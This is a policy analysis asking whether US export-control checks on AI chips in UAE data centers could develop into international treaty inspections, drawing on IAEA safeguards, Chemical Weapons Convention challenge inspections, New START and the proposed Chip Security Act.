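BIS told its auditors that it could not usefully set a number of checks, but states agreed more than fifty years ago on a formula for the maximum number of inspector-days at nuclear plants. For a plant handling plutonium, the annual ceiling is 30 × √E, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kilograms could therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much could receive twice as many. The ceiling for such a plant is never lower than 450 days, while for a reactor it is 50. The IAEA may use fewer days than the ceiling allows.

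Challenge inspections follow the timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

- At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, the OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect.
- Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 36 hours, the state takes the team to the edge of the site.
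- The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the site's boundary.
- Within 108 hours of arriving in the country, the team must have access inside.

Four and a half days would give a data center's owner time to delete usage logs or send a model's weights over a network. The vehicle records would not reveal either, though they would make it hard to truck out racks of chips unnoticed.

The convention also lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. A US end-use check in China goes ahead only if the Chinese government accepts it.

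### Independent inspectors or reciprocity

The fourth test is whether the inspectors answer to more than one interested party or, failing that, whether each side can inspect the other on the same terms. The OPCW forbids its inspectors to seek or receive instructions from any government. A challenge inspection team cannot include citizens of the requesting state or the inspected state.

Under New START, American officials inspected Russian bases and Russian officials inspected American ones, with no independent inspectorate. This discouraged unreasonable demands, because a US team that asked for too much in Russia could expect Russian inspectors to do the same in the United States. Its weakness was that either country could end the inspections by refusing to admit the other's inspectors, as Russia did.

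### Managed access

Managed access lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, provided it gives inspectors another way to answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

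The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a similar rule, and New START let the host cover its warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Escorts often put such rules into practice. In its guidance, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts both to protect a factory's confidential information and to clear up inspectors' doubts. The IAEA must also protect commercial secrets that its staff learn.

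Inspectors can do much of their work at a chemical plant with the computers switched off, because they can still take samples. At a data center, they need to examine the computers and their records, so managed access would require different tools, such as a log that shows how much computing power a customer used without revealing the customer's data.

### Disputes and refusals

Inspectors and hosts will disagree about what an agreement allows, so the sixth test is whether they have an agreed forum for disputes. Under the IAEA's model agreement, either side can ask for arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. If a seat stays empty, the president of the International Court of Justice can fill it. The panel's decisions are binding. A state cannot use arbitration to buy time, because the IAEA's board can demand urgent action while the dispute continues. Under New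 START, the two governments could discuss problems in a joint commission, but the commission could not impose a solution.

The last test is whether refusal has consequences. The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify" that the state has not diverted nuclear material. The board does not need proof of diversion, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. BIS's "unverified" rating works in much the same way, except that a single government gives the rating and a company faces the consequences.

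OPCW members can also penalize a state. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 after prolonged non-compliance, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. Under New START, the United States could respond to Russia only on its own, for example by withholding data.

### What every system has and what only some have

All three systems gave inspectors a right of entry and declarations to check. They also had agreed procedures, rules to protect secrets, a forum for disputes and some consequence for refusal.

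| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspectorate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same duties for all parties | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to undeclared sites | Yes, mainly under the Additional Protocol | Yes, by challenge inspection | No |
| Collective response to refusal | Yes | Yes | No |

Nuclear safeguards are unequal because the recognized nuclear-weapon states can choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept. An independent inspectorate probably makes this inequality easier for other states to tolerate, since the country that demands an inspection does not carry it out. A treaty can therefore lack independent inspectors or lack reciprocity, but each of these systems has at least one of the two.

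### How the US visits compare

The table below applies the seven tests to end-use checks in the UAE and to the two standing authorizations. It uses only published terms, so a private agreement between the two governments could change some of the answers.

| Test | End-use check | Data Center VEU (2024) | Approved-entity list (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty to admit inspectors | No. The UAE has made no published promise to allow visits. | Partly. The company agreed to reviews, but the rule did not require the host state to do so. | No. Approval does not require the recipient or the UAE to admit anyone. |
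| Declarations | Partly. The papers cover one shipment, not the whole site. | Yes. Applications and half-yearly reports covered sites, inventory and customers. | No. The rule requires no inventory or customer list. |
| Agreed notice and access | No. BIS sets deadlines for its own staff but has no published terms with the UAE. | No. The rule left the notice period and the extent of access open. | No. The rule has no procedure for visits. |
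| Independence or reciprocity | No. A US officer makes the check, and the UAE has no matching right in the United States. | No. US officials would have made the reviews, with no matching right for the host. | No. US officials grant the approvals and would make any visit. |
| Managed access | No. The UAE can close off a room without offering the officer another way to get an answer. | No. A company could sometimes withhold customers' names, but the rule had no procedure for protecting secrets during a visit. | No. The rule does not address secrets at a site. |
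| Dispute procedure | No. A company can ask BIS to reconsider but cannot go to a neutral body. | No. Disagreements among US agencies went to a higher US committee. | No. The rule names no forum for disputes. |
| Consequences for refusal | Partly. BIS can restrict the company, but no agreed penalty applies to the state. | Partly. BIS could withdraw the status, but the host had not agreed to any penalty. | Partly. BIS can end an approval, but the rule does not tie this to a refused visit. |

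The Data Center VEU comes closest to the standard because it required companies to declare so much. The 2026 list does worst because, although BIS can still make end-use checks on approved companies, it requires fewer declarations to compare the chips with.

The nuclear and AI rules treat military use very differently. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for certain military uses that do not involve explosives, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the agency first and keep it informed of the total quantity. The July rule in the Federal Register lets the UAE's armed forces receive AI chips without a license and does not require them to report how many they have.

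### Stray goods and exceeded limits

Even if BIS fixed every failure in the table, its officers would still be checking whether American goods had been diverted. Inspectors under an AI treaty would instead check whether any party, including the United States, had exceeded an agreed limit. Nuclear inspection began closer to the export model, when the United States checked the material it had supplied, and it later handed that work to the IAEA.

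The word "diversion" can hide this difference. In nuclear safeguards, unlike in export control, it means that a state turned its own peaceful material into weapons, which the state could do without moving anything across a border.

Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. The hypothetical Emirati site with 34,992 GB300 chips has the computing power of about 87,500 H100s. If each H100 can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the site achieves 40% of that speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and reach the limit in 33 days.

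An officer who visited on the 34th day might find every chip in place, an approved American company using them, and no breach of US rules. The officer would rate the site favorably, even though it had just broken the treaty. If the owner instead smuggled three racks to China, that would be a serious export violation, but at the same rate those racks would need almost 15 years to reach the treaty's limit.

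A treaty would also cover places and chips that end-use checks do not reach, such as data centers in Texas and Chinese-made chips in China. Even a perfect count of American chips in Abu Dhabi would not show other governments how much computing power the United States or China was using.

### What inspectors would need in a data center

Researchers who have designed AI treaties ask for far more access than BIS has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site verification of how declared groups of chips are used. Inspectors might work in the building, and the treaty's technical body could arrange for declared work to be rerun to confirm that the operator had described it honestly.

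To let inspectors check a training run, the operator would save the code, the data and the state of the model at regular points. Inspectors could then pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. If the saved points divided the run into 1,000 equal stretches and inspectors repeated 20, this would take about 2% of the original computation. But it would show only that the declared work was real. To rule out a second, secret training run, inspectors would also need to account for the rest of the site's chips.

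Under the draft, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. The draft suggests that automated monitoring could replace some of the foreign inspectors' physical access at sensitive sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals more with hidden chips. It proposes comparing a building with its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for secret rooms that could hold computers. Tamper-evident cameras could show whether anyone had moved chips or interfered with monitoring equipment. To find data centers that a state had not declared, inspectors could use suppliers' records and satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, and then visit suspicious sites. They would also need to know the industry well enough to question an odd declaration,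 such as an AI company's claim to have used $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal verification methods are not yet feasible, but argues that physical inspections can often take their place. This seems right for counting chips and checking buildings. It is a problem for checking what the chips are running, because the less inspectors can rely on automated tools, the more they need to see of customers' code and data, which are the secrets hosts will most want to protect.

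Such inspections would also need many more people. The draft treaty cites as a domestic precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Each BIS officer, by contrast, makes about three checks a week.

### Whether the standard is too high

One possible objection to this standard is that treaty inspections have missed serious violations. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but did not declare everything it had. FDD reports that OPCW teams visited nine more sites there in the first half of 2025 and gathered new information about what remained, which they could do only because the government had fallen.

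Strong inspection powers can also go unused. No member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had used other kinds of investigation instead. Of the 193 members, 51 had not designated an airport or other entry point for inspectors. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure how many.

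These cases are good evidence that treaty-grade inspection does not guarantee detection, but weaker evidence for accepting less access. Iraq hid its work at places that routine inspectors had no regular right to see, and governments responded by writing the Additional Protocol. An export control officer who sees only the sites and records that a company chooses to show would have had even less chance of finding that work.

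The objection is stronger when the only aim is to keep American chips from being diverted. BIS can count servers in Abu Dhabi without an arbitration panel, and it can cut off a dishonest buyer faster than a board of governments could agree to act. A cooperative host may also admit an officer sooner than a treaty would require. Regular declarations and a firm promise of access would probably be enough for this purpose.

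Inspections under an AI treaty would have to convince governments that do not trust one another. If a US officer reported that an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi was within the agreed limits, China would have little reason to believe it, however careful the officer had been. China could put more weight on the same finding from an international team, or from its own inspectors if it had a right to send them.

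## Whether export checks could become treaty inspections

The best reason to think that end-use checks on AI chips could grow into inspections under a treaty is the history of American nuclear inspections. In the 1950s and early 1960s, US officials visited foreign reactors to check that nobody was using American nuclear material for weapons. The Soviet Union had little reason to rely on what they reported, and the chip checks have the same problem. In 1963 the United States began handing the nuclear inspections over to the IAEA, one country at a time.

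Nobody appears to have published the full argument for such growth. It can be assembled from five premises, which officials and scholars have at most defended separately:

1. US officers already have access to companies in the UAE.
2. A supplier can demand more access as the price of supply.
3. The Gulf states want others to trust them with advanced chips.
4. Monitoring systems built for the United States could later serve other countries.
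5. Inspection by one country has become international before.

Most of the objections are also inferences from the evidence, and only a few have a named author.

### How well the premises hold up

US officers have access in the UAE, but only by invitation. The UAE has hosted a US export control officer for more than twenty years. Treaty inspections could build on that practice, but it does not commit the UAE to opening data centers.

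There is better evidence that a supplier can demand access. Akiyama writes that the United States made bilateral safeguards, the inspections and controls agreed between two countries, a condition of its help with peaceful nuclear energy. Fischer (2007), a former IAEA official, writes in *Nuclear Safeguards* that India distrusted international controls and accepted them only once it saw that it could not otherwise get American civilian nuclear technology.

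Making chip sales conditional on inspection visits works only while buyers lack a good alternative. A background paper in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, warned that suppliers who competed by offering weaker safeguards would threaten the whole system. A Chinese company that sold comparable chips without asking for visits would pose the same threat today.

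The Gulf states want to be trusted, but mainly by the United States and its partners. G42 hopes that its planned monitoring framework will become a "replicable blueprint" for the Pax Silica countries and perhaps for other "aligned partners". China is not one of them, and G42 might lose the US confidence it is trying to win if it let Chinese inspectors in.

G42's planned system would also need changes before it could serve a treaty, because it would track only US-origin chips. G42 could easily send the same data to a second recipient, but it would still control the instruments. Nuclear inspectors faced this difficulty in the 1960s. The 1965 background paper noted that a reactor's operator controlled its power meters and could falsify their readings, and that tamperproof instruments were hard to build. Simple devices that showed whether someone had opened a reactor were more promising, according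 to the paper.

### How the United States handed over its nuclear inspections

In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace program, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, and Fischer recalls that for several years afterward it had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. The United States therefore wrote its own inspection rights into its agreements with recipients. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries.

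Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1965 that these bilateral safeguards had been an interim measure. As early as 1956, the agreements included a clause about consulting on turning the safeguards over to an international agency.

A typical inspection, as the commission described it, resembled an end-use check. About three weeks beforehand, the commission asked the US embassy to notify the host government. The inspectors compared the country's records with American ones, counted fuel elements and checked serial numbers where the shipping papers listed them. But they also had regular reports from the host country on its nuclear material and could take samples back to American laboratories. BIS has no published right to such reports or samples in the UAE.

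These visits could continue despite bad relations. An American inspector accounted for all the US material in Indonesia in January 1965. By April, relations were so poor that Senator Albert Gore asked how a diplomatic break would affect the agreement.

Japan proposed in September 1958 that the IAEA take over the American inspections there, and the United States agreed to hand them over once the agency was ready, which took years. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's board spent several days in January 1959 discussing safeguards for a single Japanese reactor. In January 1961 the board approved general rules for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, and in June it approved rules for inspectors. A state could reject an inspector, insist on an escort and choose the inspector's route, and it normally got at least a week's notice.

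The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party transfer agreement on September 23, 1963. The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), sets out the mechanism:

1. Japan promised not to use the American equipment and materials on a shared list for any military purpose. The United States made the same promise about nuclear material that Japan produced with them and sent to America.
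2. The two governments jointly notified the IAEA of each transfer, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The item went on the list unless the agency replied within 30 days that it could not apply safeguards to it.
3. The United States suspended its own safeguards rights over an item for as long as it stayed on the list.
4. The IAEA inspected the items and sent both governments an updated list every three months.
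5. If a state broke the agreement and did not put things right, the agency's board could cut off assistance and call for the return of what the supplier had provided.

The agreement ran for four years from November 1, 1963, and any party could leave on six months' notice. The page for the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) lists a later protocol extending the agreement. Because the United States had only suspended its rights, it could presumably have resumed inspections if the arrangement had ended, which made the transfer much less risky.

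A country could accept IAEA inspectors and still buy directly from the United States. In 1964 Israel planned to get its reactor fuel through the agency, but instead kept the United States as its supplier and accepted IAEA safeguards. Under a similar arrangement for AI chips, BIS would still control exports while another body carried out inspections.

The United States also put pressure on Israel by extending their agreement several times, always for short periods. Seaborg explained that the United States kept extensions short while it was trying to persuade a country to accept IAEA safeguards. Once Israel agreed, the United States offered it a ten-year extension.

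By June 30, 1965, the United States had signed transfer agreements covering 13 countries (Willrich, *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, 1966). Britain had signed similar agreements with Denmark and Japan.

### Why states accepted the transfer

States that wanted American technology had to accept either American or IAEA inspectors, and the IAEA's had some advantages. Many governments feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Under the 1963 agreement, the agency could not share what it learned with any other government, including the American one, without the inspected state's consent. US officials would see inspection findings only if the agency's board received them. If BIS handed over its checks on the same terms, it too would lose its officers' trip reports.

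The United States also let the IAEA inspect some of its own reactors. It opened four small ones in 1962, and in 1964 it added the Yankee power plant in Massachusetts, which could produce more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. Two of the first three inspections at Yankee came without notice, one of them by a single Argentinian inspector. By May 1965 the IAEA had made 23 inspections at five American reactors.

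The Soviet Union at first called IAEA safeguards a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, but it began to support them in 1963. Fischer attributes this change partly to better relations with the West after the Cuban missile crisis and to China's hostility, but above all to Soviet worries about West Germany's nuclear program, which the Soviet government wanted inspectors to watch.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the IAEA's board approved the treaty's safeguards system a year later. Fischer credits the earlier inspections of individual reactors and fuel supplies with giving the treaty a tested system to build on.

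### How AI chips differ

The most important difference is that the United States already had inspection rights to transfer in the earlier case. It has no published right to enter an Emirati data center, so it would first have to obtain one.

Japan had also promised not to use American nuclear supplies for military purposes, which gave inspectors something to verify. The UAE's armed forces may receive AI chips without a license, so inspectors there would need a different promise to check, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

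Spent nuclear fuel carries physical evidence of how it was used in the reactor, which American laboratories could analyze when a country sent the fuel to the United States for reprocessing. An AI chip returned for repair has no comparable record of what it computed, so inspectors would depend on logs that someone had protected while the chip was in use.

The IAEA's founding statute allowed it to take over safeguards if two members asked. No international body has that job for AI chips, so governments would have to create one or give the work to an existing organization.

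Export checks would also have less time to become treaty inspections. Almost ten years passed between Eisenhower's announcement and the first transfer agreement, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time. The IAEA was able to start with research reactors, and Henry Smyth, the US representative to the agency, told Congress that this had given its inspectors practice before large power plants arrived. In the UAE, inspectors might have to start with one of the largest data centers in the world.

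### The case against, and some replies

US leverage is falling because chips already in Abu Dhabi keep working regardless of what BIS thinks of their owner, and approved recipients no longer need licenses for new ones. But most of the chips for the planned campus have yet to arrive. The Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt requires about 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 5-gigawatt campus would need 2.5 million, and the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would be 1.4% of the total.

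The United States therefore still has leverage, but it may not use that leverage to obtain inspections. The expiry of G42's approval on April 6, 2027, could work like the short extensions the United States gave Israel, but so far BIS has not publicly asked for access in return for a renewal.

An AI treaty would also have to cover data centers in the United States. Congress was already uneasy in 1965 about opening American reactors to inspection when no other country had volunteered its own. "I like a little quid pro quo," Representative William Bates complained.

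A partial offer of inspection can still persuade other states to join a treaty. In December 1967 the United States offered to open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance, which helped persuade West Germany and Japan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Separating out national security work would be harder for AI, since one data center can serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. The United States could more easily start by offering to open a few buildings used only for commercial work.

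The Commerce Department both promotes chip sales and checks on the buyers, and the IAEA has a similar conflict. The physicist Neuneck (2017) calls the agency's mandate contradictory from the beginning, because it is supposed to promote nuclear energy and also prevent its military use. The IAEA still became the world's nuclear inspectorate, but it answers to many governments, most of which gain nothing from a particular sale, while the Commerce Department answers only to the government that negotiated the Emirati deal. Transferring the checks to another body would solve this problem, but more American visits would not.

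A shortage of staff is one obstacle to turning export checks into treaty inspections. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026, though the IAEA began with fewer inspectors. In 1965 Smyth listed 11 of them, each from a different country. They had inspected a little over 20 facilities, most of them small.

How many inspectors a large campus needs depends on how small a theft they have to detect. Suppose the 2.5 million chips fill about 34,700 racks. If 5% of the racks were missing or false, inspectors who tested 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is only three more tests than at the hypothetical site with 486 racks. But 5% of the campus's racks would hold about 125,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of just 24 racks, inspectors would have to test about 4,070, which would take one person 17 weeks of 40 hours at ten minutes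 per rack. Twenty-five officials could not do that regularly and cover the rest of the world, so they would need automated monitoring or many more colleagues.

The Soviet example suggests that even a distrustful rival may support international inspection if it learns something it wants to know. By 1965 one of the IAEA's inspectors was a Soviet citizen, even though, as Willrich notes, the Soviet Union had put none of its own civilian nuclear activities under the agency's safeguards. China might want to know how much computing power American companies are using in the Gulf, and it might likewise take part in inspections before opening its own data centers. The United States would probably resist such a lopsided arrangement.

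The United States could also remove China's reason to take part in treaty inspections by exempting its own allies. In 1958 it let Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, inspect itself. Fischer writes that this kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe until 1978 and denied the Soviet Union any oversight of West Germany's nuclear industry, so the Soviet government had no incentive to help build the agency's safeguards. If the United States exempted the UAE from international inspection because it was a trusted ally, China could likewise have no incentive to support the inspections.

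The host government or the companies might refuse treaty inspections. The UAE already receives chips on easy terms and might see no reason to accept more inspectors. Companies would worry about their customers' secrets and their model weights. The IAEA addressed similar fears by promising confidentiality and consulting governments before it named inspectors, so that no government had to reject one publicly.

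A more serious danger is that a host will open only the sites that need foreign supplies. The US agreement with Israel covered a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. In 1965 an American official told Congress that Israel had a second reactor in the Negev Desert, of about 20 megawatts, that the agreement did not cover. Many experts believe this reactor later produced plutonium for Israeli nuclear weapons. The UAE could similarly admit inspectors to Stargate UAE but keep them out of a military data center, so an AI treaty would have to cover both.

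### Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that report their location could ease the shortage of inspectors by showing inspectors where to go and alerting them when chips move between visits. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such tracking or an alternative. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips.

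In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chips had gone to "destinations of concern". The department could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination instead of location signals.

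The quoted wording makes no exception for license-free exports, so it could restore some checks on approved recipients in the UAE. It also covers transfers from one Emirati company to another. But a US law cannot require the UAE to admit auditors, and chips that never leave the United States would be exempt. The bill would therefore help BIS more than it would help an international inspectorate.

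Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Southeast Asian case shows why randomness and short notice matter. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, eight months after G42's current approval is due to expire.

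The chip industry has publicly questioned whether location signals would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

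According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced in December 2025 a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Knowing a chip's country would help BIS detect a shipment to China, but not a move between buildings in the UAE.

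In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills for the annual defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. Rehman expected the final text in December. Negotiators could still change or drop the Chip Security Act.

### The steps between a visit and a treaty

Five steps could lead from the present arrangement to treaty inspection. No government has proposed the whole sequence.

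| Step | Who would have to agree | Has anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the conditions on approved companies | BIS, preferably with the UAE's consent | Yes. The Middle East Institute recommended publishing the November 2025 requirements. |
| Declare sites and chips | BIS and the companies, or Congress by law | Partly. The Data Center VEU required declarations, and the Chip Security Act lists inventories as an option. |
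| Sign a US–UAE agreement on access | Both governments | Partly. The AI Diffusion Rule called for agreements with host governments, but nobody is publicly known to have proposed one on visits to Emirati data centers. |
| Send joint or third-party teams | Both governments, the data centers' owners and whoever supplied the inspectors | Not for the Gulf, as far as is publicly known. The Diffusion Rule would have used private assessors, and researchers have proposed international inspectors for an AI treaty. |
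| Allow reciprocal visits | The United States, the UAE and American data-center owners, and later China | Not between the United States and the UAE, as far as is publicly known. Researchers' draft AI treaty would provide for inspections in member states. |

BIS could publish the conditions on its own. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, also wants them to become a standard framework for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. His aim is to promote sales of American technology, but common conditions would also help inspectors, because one team could apply the same rules in every country.

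The 1963 agreement with Japan offers a model for the declarations. The chip supplier and the Emirati recipient could both report each delivery within two weeks, and BIS could send them an updated inventory every three months. A company that wanted to hide chips would then need the supplier's help. BIS could require these reports when it decides whether to renew G42's approval in April 2027, though no official has publicly suggested doing so.

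An access agreement could supply the agreed notice, access and penalties that end-use checks in the UAE lack. It could also copy the 1956 clause and commit both governments to discuss a transfer to a suitable international body if one were created. Nobody is known to have proposed such a clause for AI chips. It would require very little of the two governments now and would spare them from reopening the whole agreement later.

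Joint teams could start at a small data center, as the IAEA started with small reactors. An American officer, an Emirati official and an inspector from a third country could count the racks together and write one report. China might still reject the report, but it would be harder to dismiss than one written by the Commerce Department alone.

Reciprocal visits would be the hardest to arrange, because the United States would have to open data centers on its own soil. The 1963 agreement suggests a compromise. If Japan sent nuclear material to an American plant that the United States wanted to keep closed to inspectors, the United States could put an equal amount under safeguards elsewhere for the IAEA to inspect. For AI, it could keep one data center closed to inspectors and open another with the same computing power. Inspectors could then practice on American sites without seeing military work,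 though they would learn nothing about how the closed data center was being used.
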